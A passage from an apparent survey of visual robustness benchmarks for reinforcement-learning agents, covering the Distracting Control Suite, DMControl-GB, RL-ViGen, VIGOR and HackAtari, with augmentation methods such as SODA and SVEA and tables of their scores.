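Agents also scored higher when the camera and background moved during training than when they stayed still within each episode. Stone and colleagues suggest that moving distractions show the agent more variety, since every frame is different.

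### All three distractions at once

In the benchmark itself, agents train and test with all three distractions. These are the mean scores over the six tasks for the two algorithms with RAD, with the share of the clean score in brackets:

| Condition | SAC with RAD | QT-Opt with RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 836 | 820 |
| Easy, static | 182 (22%) | 317 (39%) |
| Easy, dynamic | 270 (32%) | 343 (42%) |
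| Medium, static | 113 (14%) | 165 (20%) |
| Medium, dynamic | 89 (11%) | 103 (13%) |

Even the easy tier cut both methods' scores by more than half and changed their ranking. On clean images, SAC led by 16 points, well within the standard error of 29. With distractions, QT-Opt led in every condition. Its clearest lead was in the easy static condition, where the gap of 135 points was about five times the standard error.

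Scores varied widely between tasks in ways the averages don't show. QT-Opt with RAD averaged about the same on the static and dynamic versions of the easy tier, but on the finger task it scored 711 with static distractions and 393 with dynamic ones, while on reacher it scored 181 and 428. RAD's cropping didn't always help. On walker in the medium dynamic tier, QT-Opt scored 112 without RAD and 64 with it.

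### Why separate tests understate the damage

Stone and colleagues checked whether the separate effects could predict the combined one. With dynamic distractions at the easy settings, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its clean score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed, and 87% when only the background did. If each distraction took away its usual share regardless of the others, the agent would keep:

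0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87 ≈ 0.68

It kept 0.42, scoring 343 points against a prediction of about 554. The combined score was below the prediction in all 16 comparisons, which covered four methods, two tiers and both settings.

Averaging over tasks could produce some of this shortfall. If the camera ruins one task and the background ruins another, multiplying the two averages gives too high a prediction even when the distractions do not interact. The lowest prediction without interaction comes from adding the losses, 20% + 3% + 13% = 36%, which leaves 0.64. The observed 0.42 is far below that, so the distractions did make each other worse.

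The same check gives much weaker evidence of compounding for static distractions than for dynamic ones. In the easy static tier, QT-Opt with RAD had a predicted share of 0.48 and an observed share of 0.39. Adding the losses gives 0.40, so averaging could account for nearly all of the difference. In the medium dynamic tier, the predicted share was 0.39 and adding the losses gives 0.26, but the observed share was only 0.13.

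One possible explanation is that an agent can use several cues to find the robot in the image, and the combined test disturbs them all. The agent can still recognise the robot by its colour when only the background changes, or by its position when only the colours change. It can also use motion when the camera and background are still, because anything that moves between two frames is then part of the task. This cue is disturbed when the camera moves, because everything in the image moves with it.

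An agent that does well on each type of distraction separately could still fail when several occur together. *VIGOR* (2026) defines seven types on the same family of tasks, including the colour of the light and of the background, and good results on all seven would not guarantee a good result on a combination of them.

### What an agent can score without seeing

An agent may be able to score 103 out of 1,000 without seeing the robot, so that score is not necessarily a sign of skill. To find out how much an agent can earn without useful images, Stone and colleagues turned the camera backwards so that nothing relevant to the task was in view, and kept the other settings of the medium tier.

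This "blind" baseline is a stricter comparison than a random agent because a blind agent still gets rewards during training, so it can learn a routine that earns some points wherever the robot is. In the medium dynamic tier, the agents that could see scored only slightly higher than the blind one.

Suppose the blind agent scored 80. In the medium dynamic tier, QT-Opt with RAD kept 13% of its clean score (103 of 820), but only about 3% of its points above the blind level, (103 − 80) ÷ (820 − 80). Differences between methods also mean little this close to the blind level. An agent that scores 14 points higher may have found a slightly better routine without getting any better at seeing the robot.

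### An agent that predicts what comes next

By the end of 2021, Srivastava and colleagues had achieved far higher scores with an agent called CoRe, which has a memory and learns to predict a compact code for the next image. Contrastive learning trains the agent to make its prediction match the code of the true next image more closely than the codes of other images. Because the agent doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, it doesn't need to model every detail of a background video.

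These are mean scores with dynamic distractions:

| Tier | QT-Opt with RAD, 500,000 steps | CoRe, 500,000 steps | CoRe, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 820 | 853 | 879 |
| Easy | 343 | 586 | 722 |
| Medium | 103 | 480 | 684 |
| Hard | – | 307 | 467 |

Srivastava and colleagues tested CoRe on videos it had not seen and averaged its scores over ten training runs per task. In the medium tier, CoRe kept 56% of its clean score after the shorter training and 78% after the longer one. Earlier agents had scored close to the blind baseline there, but CoRe's results show that the tier was quite learnable.

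Srivastava and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. In the medium dynamic tier, SAC with RAD scored 89. Adding a memory raised this to 198, and also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised it to 244. Training it to reconstruct the image as well lowered the score to 147. The complete CoRe agent scored 480.

With moving backgrounds as the only distraction, CoRe's mean score on unseen videos rose from 665 after training on two videos to 855 after training on 60, which matches its clean score of 853. The levelling-off that Stone and colleagues observed was therefore a limit of their agents, and training on more videos can entirely remove the drop in score on new backgrounds. CoRe's much lower score in the hard tier must come from the colours, the camera or the combination.

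CoRe's weakest task in the easy tier was reacher, where it scored 340, compared with 428 for QT-Opt with RAD. The target stays in the same place throughout an episode, so its position doesn't help distinguish one image of that episode from another, and contrastive learning tends to discard it. CoRe's reacher score was higher in the medium dynamic tier, at 445, which Srivastava and colleagues take as a sign that more varied distractions help training. But that increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, and with static distractions the score fell from 319 to 219.

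### Different tests under the same name

Later researchers have used the suite in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. In *VIBR*, Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two views of every moment, one clean and one with distractions at the easy level, training their value estimates to agree across the two. They tested the agents at five levels, from clean images to β = 0.3 with 50 unseen videos. Averaged over the four distracted levels, the method's interquartile mean (IQM) was 65% higher than the best alternative's.

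The VIBR paper describes its method as the first with non-trivial performance at the hardest level, although CoRe had already scored 467 in the hard tier. The claim can hold only for agents that had not trained on such strong distractions. CoRe was trained and tested in the hard tier, while VIBR was tested on larger changes than any it had seen in training.

Dupuis and colleagues also give a real example of a misleading generalization gap. When they trained VIBR with medium distractions instead of easy ones, its score at the medium test level fell, but its relative gap there shrank because its score on clean images fell even further.

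Grooten and colleagues used the suite at β = 0.1 for a zero-shot test, the main design in the DMControl-GB benchmark. MaDi scored 477 on ball in cup, 252 on cartpole and 211 on finger. These scores are much lower than those of the best agents that trained with distractions, but MaDi had not trained on the suite's distractions.

*TaskSense* changes only the background and keeps the colours and camera fixed. The original suite plays the background video smoothly, but *TaskSense* switches to an unrelated frame at every step, which makes the distraction harsher. Because of these differences, its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original suite.

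Such choices can reverse a method's ranking. DBC, which groups situations by the rewards they lead to, was the best alternative to VIBR in the 2023 tests, where every method also trained on clean views. Three years later, in tests without clean training views, it came last of eleven methods, with a mean score of 68.

### The scores in November 2026

Those later tests come from *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, VIBES, summarises everything it has seen in a compact internal state. It trains this state to predict the reward and the next internal state, without reconstructing the image. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the next state more accurately using the full history. If it succeeds, the internal state is missing useful information, and training pushes the agent to include it.

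These are the mean scores in the easy dynamic tier after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 343 ± 43 |
| DreamerV3 (12 million parameters) | 277 ± 10 |

With the same amount of training, VIBES scored twice as high as the best agent in the original study, so the 2021 scores are out of date. But the suite is not solved, as VIBES is still 119 points below the score of QT-Opt with RAD on clean images. CoRe had already reached 722 in this tier in 2021, with twice as much training, and it remained ahead on the finger and walker tasks. Freed and colleagues did not test the medium or hard tiers, where distractions lower scores much more.

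The largest improvement was on reacher, where VIBES scored 930 and the best earlier method, HRSSM, scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect, which leaves out the target. VIBES has to predict the reward, which requires information about the target's position.

They also tested altered versions of VIBES. The mean score was 606 without the adversary and 417 with image reconstruction in its place, so reconstruction hurt performance, as it had for Srivastava and colleagues.

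Reconstruction was much less harmful when the background was static. In a second benchmark, a simulated robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of scans of real rooms, with one room per episode. DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images, scored 607 on lifting the cube and 851 on turning the tap, while VIBES scored 562 and 757. Neither difference was statistically significant, and VIBES had less than a third as many parameters.

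Freed and colleagues then examined the two agents' internal states. For each image in the cube task, they found the five images from other episodes that produced the most similar states. In DreamerV3, 41% of these showed the same room as the original image, compared with 8% in VIBES and about 1% expected by chance. DreamerV3 had therefore stored a lot of information about the room, yet it lifted the cube at least as well as VIBES, which shows that an agent can represent irrelevant scenery without performing worse.

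## Training in one plain scene and testing in many: DMControl-GB and RL-ViGen

In the main benchmark of the Distracting Control Suite, agents train with the distractions present. A robot in use will also meet changes it wasn't trained on. DMControl-GB and RL-ViGen test for this by training every agent in one unchanging scene and then testing it with altered visuals. DMControl-GB became a standard test for methods that randomly alter training images, and RL-ViGen extended its design to driving, indoor navigation and robot hands.

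### Four test sets

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, or DMControl-GB. It uses five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: walker walk, walker stand, cartpole, ball in cup and finger. Agents train for 500,000 steps in the ordinary scene and then face four zero-shot tests:

| Test set | What changes |
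|---|---|
| color_easy | Random colours for the background, the floor and the robot |
| color_hard | The same, with stronger changes |
| video_easy | A video replaces the sky, but the floor stays |
| video_hard | A video replaces the whole background, including the floor |

The camera never moves, and the physics stays the same. The step from video_easy to video_hard removes the familiar floor. It can also remove shadows, one of the spurious features that Hansen and Wang found agents tended to rely on.

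### Two ways to alter a training image

Data augmentation is meant to prevent such reliance by randomly altering the training images. Weak augmentations, such as cropping or shifting by a few pixels, help an agent learn faster but barely improve its performance in new scenes. Strong augmentations can improve it more, but they make learning slower and less stable. Hansen and Wang used two strong augmentations.

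**Random convolution** passes the image through a network layer with random weights. In the simplest case, the layer computes each new pixel from a single original pixel. If the original pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the random weights for the new red value are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, then the new red value is 0.08 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.48. Other random weights give the new green and blue values. In practice, the layer also mixes in neighbouring pixels, which changes textures. The same weights apply across the whole image, so the robot's outline usually survives while its colours change.

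**Random overlay** blends the image with an unrelated photograph:

new pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × photograph pixel

Hansen and Wang set α to 0.5 and drew the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. A pixel of brightness 0.6 blended with a photograph pixel of brightness 0.2 becomes 0.4.

### SODA: altered images for the encoder only

Agents that learned to act directly from strongly altered images often failed or settled on poor policies. Hansen and Wang's method, SODA (soft data augmentation), therefore keeps these images away from the reward-based part of training. It separates the agent's encoder from its policy, which acts on the encoder's features. Training then alternates between two kinds of update:

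1. The agent learns to earn reward from ordinary images, which SODA crops but does not otherwise alter.
2. After every second such update, SODA takes some stored images and makes an altered copy of each.
3. The encoder and two small extra networks turn the altered copy into a list of 100 numbers.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, with its own extra network, turns the original image into another 100 numbers.
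5. SODA scales both lists to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to reduce the squared distance between them.

The encoder thus learns to give similar features for a robot in front of a plain sky and the same robot with a photograph of a kitchen overlaid on the image. The policy uses the same encoder, so it benefits even though it never trains on the altered copies. After training, SODA discards the extra networks.

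### Why strong augmentation upsets value learning

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, looked for the cause of the instability. The agents they studied estimate each action's value, meaning its eventual reward. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

target = reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the best next action

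Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent values the next image at 50, so the training target is 50.5. If random overlays make the agent value that same image at 40 one time and 60 another, the target is 40.6 the first time and 60.4 the second, although nothing in the task has changed. The agent learns its value estimates from these targets and uses them to compute later targets, so the errors can compound.

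The second problem is that strongly altered images are hard to learn from, even with a steady target. If they dominate training, the agent's estimates for ordinary images get worse too.

Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA (stabilized Q-value estimation under augmentation), alters only the current image and always computes the target from an ordinary next image. It also keeps an unaltered copy of the current image in every update:

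loss = ½ × (value of ordinary image − target)² + ½ × (value of altered image − target)²

The policy learns from ordinary images alone and shares the encoder, as in SODA. To see which parts mattered, Hansen and colleagues tested variants on walker walk with random convolution. These are mean returns over five training runs:

| Variant | Training scene | color_hard |
|---|---|---|
| No strong augmentation (DrQ) | 892 | 520 |
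| Altered images in both the estimate and the target | 560 | 569 |
| Altered images in the estimate only | 596 | 569 |
| Ordinary and altered images in the estimate, altered target | 872 | 605 |
| Ordinary and altered images in the estimate, ordinary target (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |

On this task, the recovery in training came mostly from the ordinary copies. A clean target alone raised the training score by only 36 points. With the ordinary copies already in use, adding a clean target raised the test score by 155 points, but that gain is less than twice its standard error. Hansen and colleagues conclude from a wider set of tasks that both parts contribute.

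They also replaced the usual convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. DrQ's color_hard score then fell from 520 to 94, although DrQ did slightly better in the training scene. With SVEA, the transformer scored 877, which suggests that augmentation can matter more when the network is more flexible.

In a simulated task where a robot reaches for a mark, an agent trained on convolved images throughout succeeded 77% of the time in the altered scenes but only 59% in the ordinary one. With SVEA, the success rates were 89% in the altered scenes and 100% in the ordinary one. The robot arms that Dai and colleagues trained with randomisation had a similar weakness in their plain scene to the agent trained on convolved images.

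### Scores by tier, and a tier called solved

Averaged over the five tasks, the published scores from 2020 and 2021 were:

| Test set | RAD (cropping only) | SODA, convolution | SODA, overlay | SVEA, convolution | SVEA, overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| color_easy | 744 | – | 891 | – | – |
| color_hard | 568 | 850 | 826 | 895 | 889 |
| video_easy | 521 | 583 | 810 | 687 | 848 |
| video_hard | 106 | – | 442 | – | 468 |

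Hansen and colleagues left color_easy out of their 2021 tests because they considered it already solved, meaning that agents scored close to what they did in the training scene. SODA had reached 969 out of 1,000 on ball in cup and 960 on walker stand, but 811 on walker walk, which left some room for improvement.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading methods score so close to the ceiling that it can no longer rank them. Color_hard was nearly saturated by 2021. SVEA's two versions differed on it by 6 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Video_hard was far from saturated, but it could not separate the leaders either, because SVEA's 26-point lead over SODA is only about one standard error.

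A saturated tier can still catch failures. Even on color_easy, RAD, which had learned only from cropped images, scored almost 150 points below SODA. New kinds of agent can also fail colour tests that older ones pass. In 2026, the strong general-purpose agent TD-MPC2 dropped to about a third of the full score when the background colour changed a lot.

### Does the training give away the test?

Overlay augmentation puts a random photograph over the robot's surroundings, and the video tests put random footage behind the robot. An agent trained with overlays might therefore score well on the video tests only because the augmentation resembles them.

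The table partly supports this objection. Convolution and overlay performed similarly on color_hard, but on video_easy overlay scored 227 points higher with SODA and 161 higher with SVEA. Both gaps are too large to be chance. Hansen and Wang suggest that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, such as local changes of colour and texture.

"Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation" answers the objection by arguing that overlay also works on random colours, which it hardly resembles. SODA with overlay beat RAD by 258 points on color_hard. But blending in a photograph shifts the colour of every pixel, including the robot's, so overlay resembles random colours more closely than this answer suggests.

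An augmentation can also fail even when it resembles the changes in the test. Hansen and Wang trained a simulated arm to push a cube, then tested it with random colours and changes of camera, lighting and texture. SODA with convolution, the augmentation that recolours everything, scored 1.4. The same algorithm without strong augmentation scored 7.2, and SODA with overlay scored 18.0.

Better evidence comes from changes that overlays don't imitate. In *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025) blacked out a random quarter of each image on the same five tasks. SGQN, which trains with overlays and uses saliency maps to focus on the pixels that matter to its decisions, averaged 748 on video_hard but only 276 on the masked images. Another method averaged 895 on the masked images, so they still contained most of the information the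 tasks required, at least for an agent with a memory and practice on such images.

SGQN did much better with a moving camera, averaging 815. Overlays don't imitate camera movement, so this result counts against the simplest form of the objection. But small random shifts of the image imitate camera movement slightly, and most of these agents also train with shifts or crops.

The objection is therefore partly right. Strong augmentation improves robustness to more than one test, but the benefit shrinks as the test becomes less like the augmentation. A fair evaluation needs visual changes that the method's designers did not anticipate.

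### Cleaning the picture during the test

If nobody can anticipate every change, an agent might instead adapt when the change arrives. Zhou and colleagues' method, SCMA, leaves the policy as it is and learns to turn altered images back into ordinary ones:

1. In the plain scene, train a policy and a world model, a network that predicts what comes next from past images and actions.
2. Run the policy in the altered scene and record the images, actions and rewards.
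3. Train a cleaning network so that the cleaned images agree with what the world model predicts.
4. Require a second network to recover the altered image from the cleaned one. Otherwise, the cleaner could output a tidy picture of some other moment.
5. Require the cleaned images to predict the rewards correctly.

This resembles the translator that Gamrian and Goldberg built for Breakout, with a world model to judge the result. On video_hard, the mean scores over the five tasks were:

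| Method | Learns in the altered scene? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SCMA | Yes, with rewards | 841 |
| SGQN | No | 748 |
| SVEA | No | 468 |
| SCMA | Yes, without rewards | 317 |
| PAD, an earlier adaptive method | Yes, without rewards | 159 |

Most of SCMA's success comes from the rewards. Without them, its score fell sharply on four of the five tasks and stayed high only on finger, at 769. Zhou and colleagues explain that rewards help the cleaner focus on small but important details, such as the ball in the ball-in-cup task. A simulator provides rewards automatically, but a robot in someone's kitchen may have no way to measure them.

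SCMA scored 841 after adapting for up to 400,000 steps in the altered scene, so this is also not a zero-shot score. That is nearly as many steps as a DMControl-GB agent gets for all its training, although on most tasks a tenth of them brought SCMA close to its final result. Without any adaptation, SVEA scored higher than SCMA on three color_hard tasks.

The main practical advantage is that one cleaner can work with several policies. Zhou and colleagues trained a cleaner on images collected by one agent and then attached it to SGQN. SGQN's average on the masked images rose from 276 to 519 without any change to SGQN's policy.

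### RL-ViGen: more tasks and more kinds of change

DMControl-GB tests a few simple simulated bodies, always seen from outside. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, warned that researchers were competing for high scores on such narrow benchmarks and might be overfitting their methods to them. They kept the single training scene and zero-shot test but widened the tasks to five families:

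- walking robots and other simulated bodies
- robot arms working at a table
- a many-jointed robot hand that opens doors, hammers nails and turns a pen
- driving
- finding a place inside a building.

The changes also come in five kinds: colours and backgrounds, lighting, camera view, the layout of the scene, and the robot's body. Only the first two are clearly appearance shifts. New layouts and bodies can change which action is best, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

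Yuan and colleagues compared eight methods, with five training runs each, and none was best everywhere. PIE-G, which starts from a network trained on ordinary photographs, led indoors and with the robot hand. SRM, which removes random bands of coarse or fine detail from the training images, led in driving, where the test levels vary the rain, the wetness of the road and the light. SGQN coped best with large changes of camera view but did poorly in the first-person tasks. They suggest that SGQN had learned to pick out a robot in the centre of the image, and a driver's view doesn't contain one.

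DrQ showed some robustness in driving, but Yuan and colleagues suspect this was because it had learned to take much the same actions whatever it saw.

No method did well with new road layouts or new robot arms. In the layout test, agents trained on highways had to drive through narrow streets, tunnels and roundabouts, in heavy rain at sunset. The weather changed too, so the low scores do not show how much of the failure came from the roads.

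The table-top tasks come in easy, hard and extreme tiers. Each tier consists of preset scenes that combine several changes, so you can't tell from a low score which change caused it. The tiers do show how quickly a method's performance drops. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on opening a door, SGQN fell from 391 in the easy tier to 160 in the extreme tier, and SVEA fell from 268 to 62. SRM was close to the leader in the easy tier with 337, but scored 31 in the extreme tier, only 9% of its easy-tier score.

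All these agents learn by trial and error, whereas DMC-VB, a benchmark from 2024, is for agents that learn only from recorded data. It includes recordings of a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, made by policies that range from random to expert, with changes to the background, body colour and camera view. It also includes a four-legged "ant" that finds its way through seven mazes with varied wall and floor textures. An agent may do badly in a new scene simply because the recordings it learned from were poor examples.

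### Nine methods and seven changes in October 2026

*VIGOR* provides the most recent broad comparison. It follows RL-ViGen's zero-shot design, with six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, four table-top tasks and ten training runs per method. On the Control Suite it applies seven changes one at a time, each at an easy and a hard level:

- the robot's colour
- the background colour
- a background video, which covers only the sky at the easy level and the floor as well at the hard level
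- a small shift in the point the camera follows
- the position of the light
- the colour of the light
- a light that circles the robot.

The table-top tasks use RL-ViGen's three tiers. These are the mean returns over all tasks, changes and levels:

| Method | Uses a world model? | Control Suite | Table-top tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | Yes | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | No | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | No | 726 | 83 |
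| SimGRL | No | 710 | 40 |
| HRSSM | Yes | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | No | 626 | 41 |
| Dr. G | Yes | 624 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 599 | 40 |

On the Control Suite, VIGOR beats SRM by only 3.4%, and on cartpole the two differ by 0.3 points. Its lead is much larger on the table-top tasks, though these are far from solved. VIGOR averaged 333 on inserting a peg into a hole, but only 35 on lifting a cube and 16 on fitting a nut. The comparison leaves out some strong methods, including SGQN and PIE-G.

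With hard changes, TD-MPC2's normalised score, where 1 is the top score, fell to about 0.32 for background colour, 0.32 for light colour and 0.05 for background video. DreamerV3 also dropped sharply on these three and on camera shifts. VIGOR came first or close to first on every type of change except background video. SimGRL scored highest there, with about 0.79 at the hard level. It trains with overlays on every image, which closely resemble the video backgrounds used in the test, but it came only fourth overall.

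### Why world models were fragile

TD-MPC2 learned fastest in the plain scene but came last in the altered ones. It chooses each action by predicting several steps ahead, and *VIGOR* attributes its weakness in altered scenes to this planning. If a new background distorts the agent's internal state at the start, every predicted step builds on the error. DreamerV3 doesn't plan ahead while acting, but its memory can carry an error from one step to the next.

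VIGOR adds three things to TD-MPC2: it overlays photographs on only half of each batch of training images, trains the world model to make the same predictions from altered images as from nearly ordinary ones, and aligns the encoder's features much as SODA does. On two Control Suite tasks, using strongly altered images for the whole batch reduced the score to 48% of the full method's, while using only small shifts reduced it to 83%. On two table-top tasks, strongly altered images gave 62% and small shifts 47%. Strong augmentation was more valuable when the visual changes were harder, but mixing in milder images was better on both benchmarks.

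World models are therefore not fragile by nature. Adding the same three parts to DreamerV3 raised its mean score from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite and from 64 to 98 on the table-top tasks, though its score on lifting a cube fell from 24 to 13.

The researchers also tried two other augmentations, random convolution and SRM's removal of detail. Scores on three tasks stayed high, and the researchers call the method's robustness "augmentation-agnostic". That claim is hard to accept in full, because their own breakdown by type shows that the version with convolution did well on colours but dropped sharply on background videos, the same pattern as with SODA and SVEA.

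None of the nine methods performed well when the camera was rotated. Shifting the camera slightly leaves the robot's shape much the same, but rotating it changes the apparent length of the limbs and which parts hide others. In some of these tests, the cart and pole were completely out of view, so no agent could have done well from those images. Where the robot stayed in view, the failures show a limit of training on recoloured and overlaid images, which don't show the robot from new angles.

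## Recoloured and simplified Atari games, with people as the comparison

DMControl-GB and RL-ViGen compare agents only with other agents. A low score on their hardest tiers could mean the agents are fragile or the altered task is hard for anyone. HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, tries to separate these explanations by testing people too. Many of its alterations make a game easier. People mostly scored higher on the altered versions, while agents trained on the originals often scored close to nothing.

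### Rewriting the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, so giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line.

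Finding the right cell can take some work. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, but only writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step.

Turning the cars black is an appearance shift. Stopping the cars, removing enemies and loading a different maze are gameplay changes, which can alter the best action and so make a drop in score harder to interpret. The collection had 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 and more than 200 variations a year later.

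### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the two are usually at about the same height. An agent can therefore return the ball by matching the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and training rewards both.

Delfosse and colleagues separate these two strategies with a "lazy" opponent:

1. At every step, they check which way the ball is moving.
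2. While it moves towards the agent, they keep writing the opponent's old height back into memory, so the paddle stays where it hit the ball.
3. Once the agent has returned the ball, they let the opponent move normally again.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 30 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 60. An ordinary opponent would have followed the ball to about 60, but the lazy one is still at 30, so an agent that copies the opponent's paddle position misses by 30. The game is no harder than before, because the ball moves the same way and the opponent starts its next return from a worse position.

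On a scale from −21 to 21, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 against the usual opponent and −12.6 against the lazy one. PPO agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the altered game still contains all the information an agent needs to play well. In earlier work that Delfosse and colleagues cite, hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball.

Saliency maps had not shown that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. They highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that tracks the ball and aims past the opponent.

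Blüml and colleagues later repeated the test with six algorithms. Five algorithms' scores fell to between −18 and −13. The score of the sixth, IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortcut is therefore common, but an agent can learn Pong without depending on it.

### Six algorithms on 17 games

The full comparison covers 32 variations of 17 games, with one to four per game. Besides PPO and IMPALA, it includes DQN and three algorithms based on it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN). Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded most of the others. These agents had learned from 200 million frames of the original games, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, and got no further training before the test.

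According to the appendix, each version of a game was tested over 30 episodes, ten for each of three seeds. But according to a figure caption, three separately trained agents were tested over 30 episodes each, and the main text refers to "evaluation seeds". It is therefore unclear how many independent training runs each score is based on. This uncertainty matters little when a score falls from thousands of points to zero, but it matters more for smaller differences.

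The main summary scales scores to those of expert human players and averages them by IQM. Another measure tracks each player's change:

performance change = (altered score above random − original score above random) ÷ size of the original score above random

A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, so its margin over the random agent fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6.

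Every algorithm's average dropped on the variations. IMPALA's stayed above expert level, though the expert scores come from the original games and may not suit the altered ones. On the 15 variations that people also played, IMPALA still lost more than half its performance on ten. These are some of the raw scores, before and after a gameplay change:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
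| Pong, lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Riverraid, shooting only when unavoidable | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
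| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields just three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while PPO's fell only from 1,406 to 1,158.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's advantage may come from how it collects data and updates its policy. They also point to its network, which is more complex than the standard one. But according to their appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style network too, which contradicts the main text. If the appendix is right, the network alone can't explain why IMPALA was more robust than PPO.

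### What recolouring alone does

The averages mix colour changes with gameplay changes. The appendix lists scores for every variation, so the colour-only results can be read separately:

| Game and new colours | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random agent, new colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 |
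| Breakout, red bricks | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 1 |
| Freeway, black cars | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 0 |
| Riverraid, new colour scheme | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 1,476 |

Colour changes hurt agents most when they affected the objects an agent has to track. In Breakout, making the bricks red barely affected PPO's score, but making the paddle and ball red cut it by 99%. In Boxing, all six algorithms lost their entire advantage over random play, and in Riverraid, every algorithm tested did worse than random play.

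These PPO agents see only greyscale frames, so turning a ball red changes only its brightness for them. If the new brightness is close to the background's, the agents may have trouble making out the ball, though a person watching in colour would not. Some of these tests could therefore break Irpan and Song's rule about sufficient information.

Retraining agents on the changed colours can show whether a drop in score comes from poor visibility or from unfamiliarity. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on Freeway with black cars, where it scored 32.7, compared with 24.6 for agents trained only on the original colours. The black cars were therefore visible enough, and the original agents lost points because they had never seen them. The same test with the red ball and the red boxer would show how much poor visibility contributed to the much larger drops in those games.

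Other studies use broader colour tests for Breakout. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recolours either the bricks, or the score display and the wall above it, so that both changes affect a similar number of pixels. This helps to separate the effect of changing an important object from the effect of making the picture unfamiliar.

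### Agents that receive objects

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that get information about objects instead of the raw picture. Some receive the object masks or binary masks (plain white boxes) from the earlier study of object-centric attention, and others receive lists of objects and their positions. Recolouring hardly affected most of these agents. The two kinds of mask differed much as they had in the earlier study. With a red paddle and ball in Breakout, agents with binary masks went from 259 to 256, while agents with object masks fell from 216 to 99.

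This robustness is largely built in, because software again finds the objects for the agent. It often does so by reading their positions from the console's memory, and changing the colours does not alter those positions.

Gameplay changes remained a problem. The score of agents with binary masks fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped in Freeway, and from 8,425 to 0 when the dangers were removed from Kangaroo. When the two boxers swapped places, their score dropped from 96 to −65, while PPO on ordinary frames dropped only from 99 to 57. White boxes look much alike, so the binary-mask agents may have told the boxers apart by where they stood. But agents whose masks preserved the boxers' appearance also dropped to −53, so this can't be the whole explanation.

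Pong was an exception, as both kinds of mask agent still scored 12 against the lazy opponent, compared with −15 for PPO on ordinary frames. SCoBots, which use a decision tree to choose actions from object information, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. They lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 variations that people played.

### People on the same games

Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and assigned each one a game. The players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. They earned £7, plus up to £3 depending on their scores.

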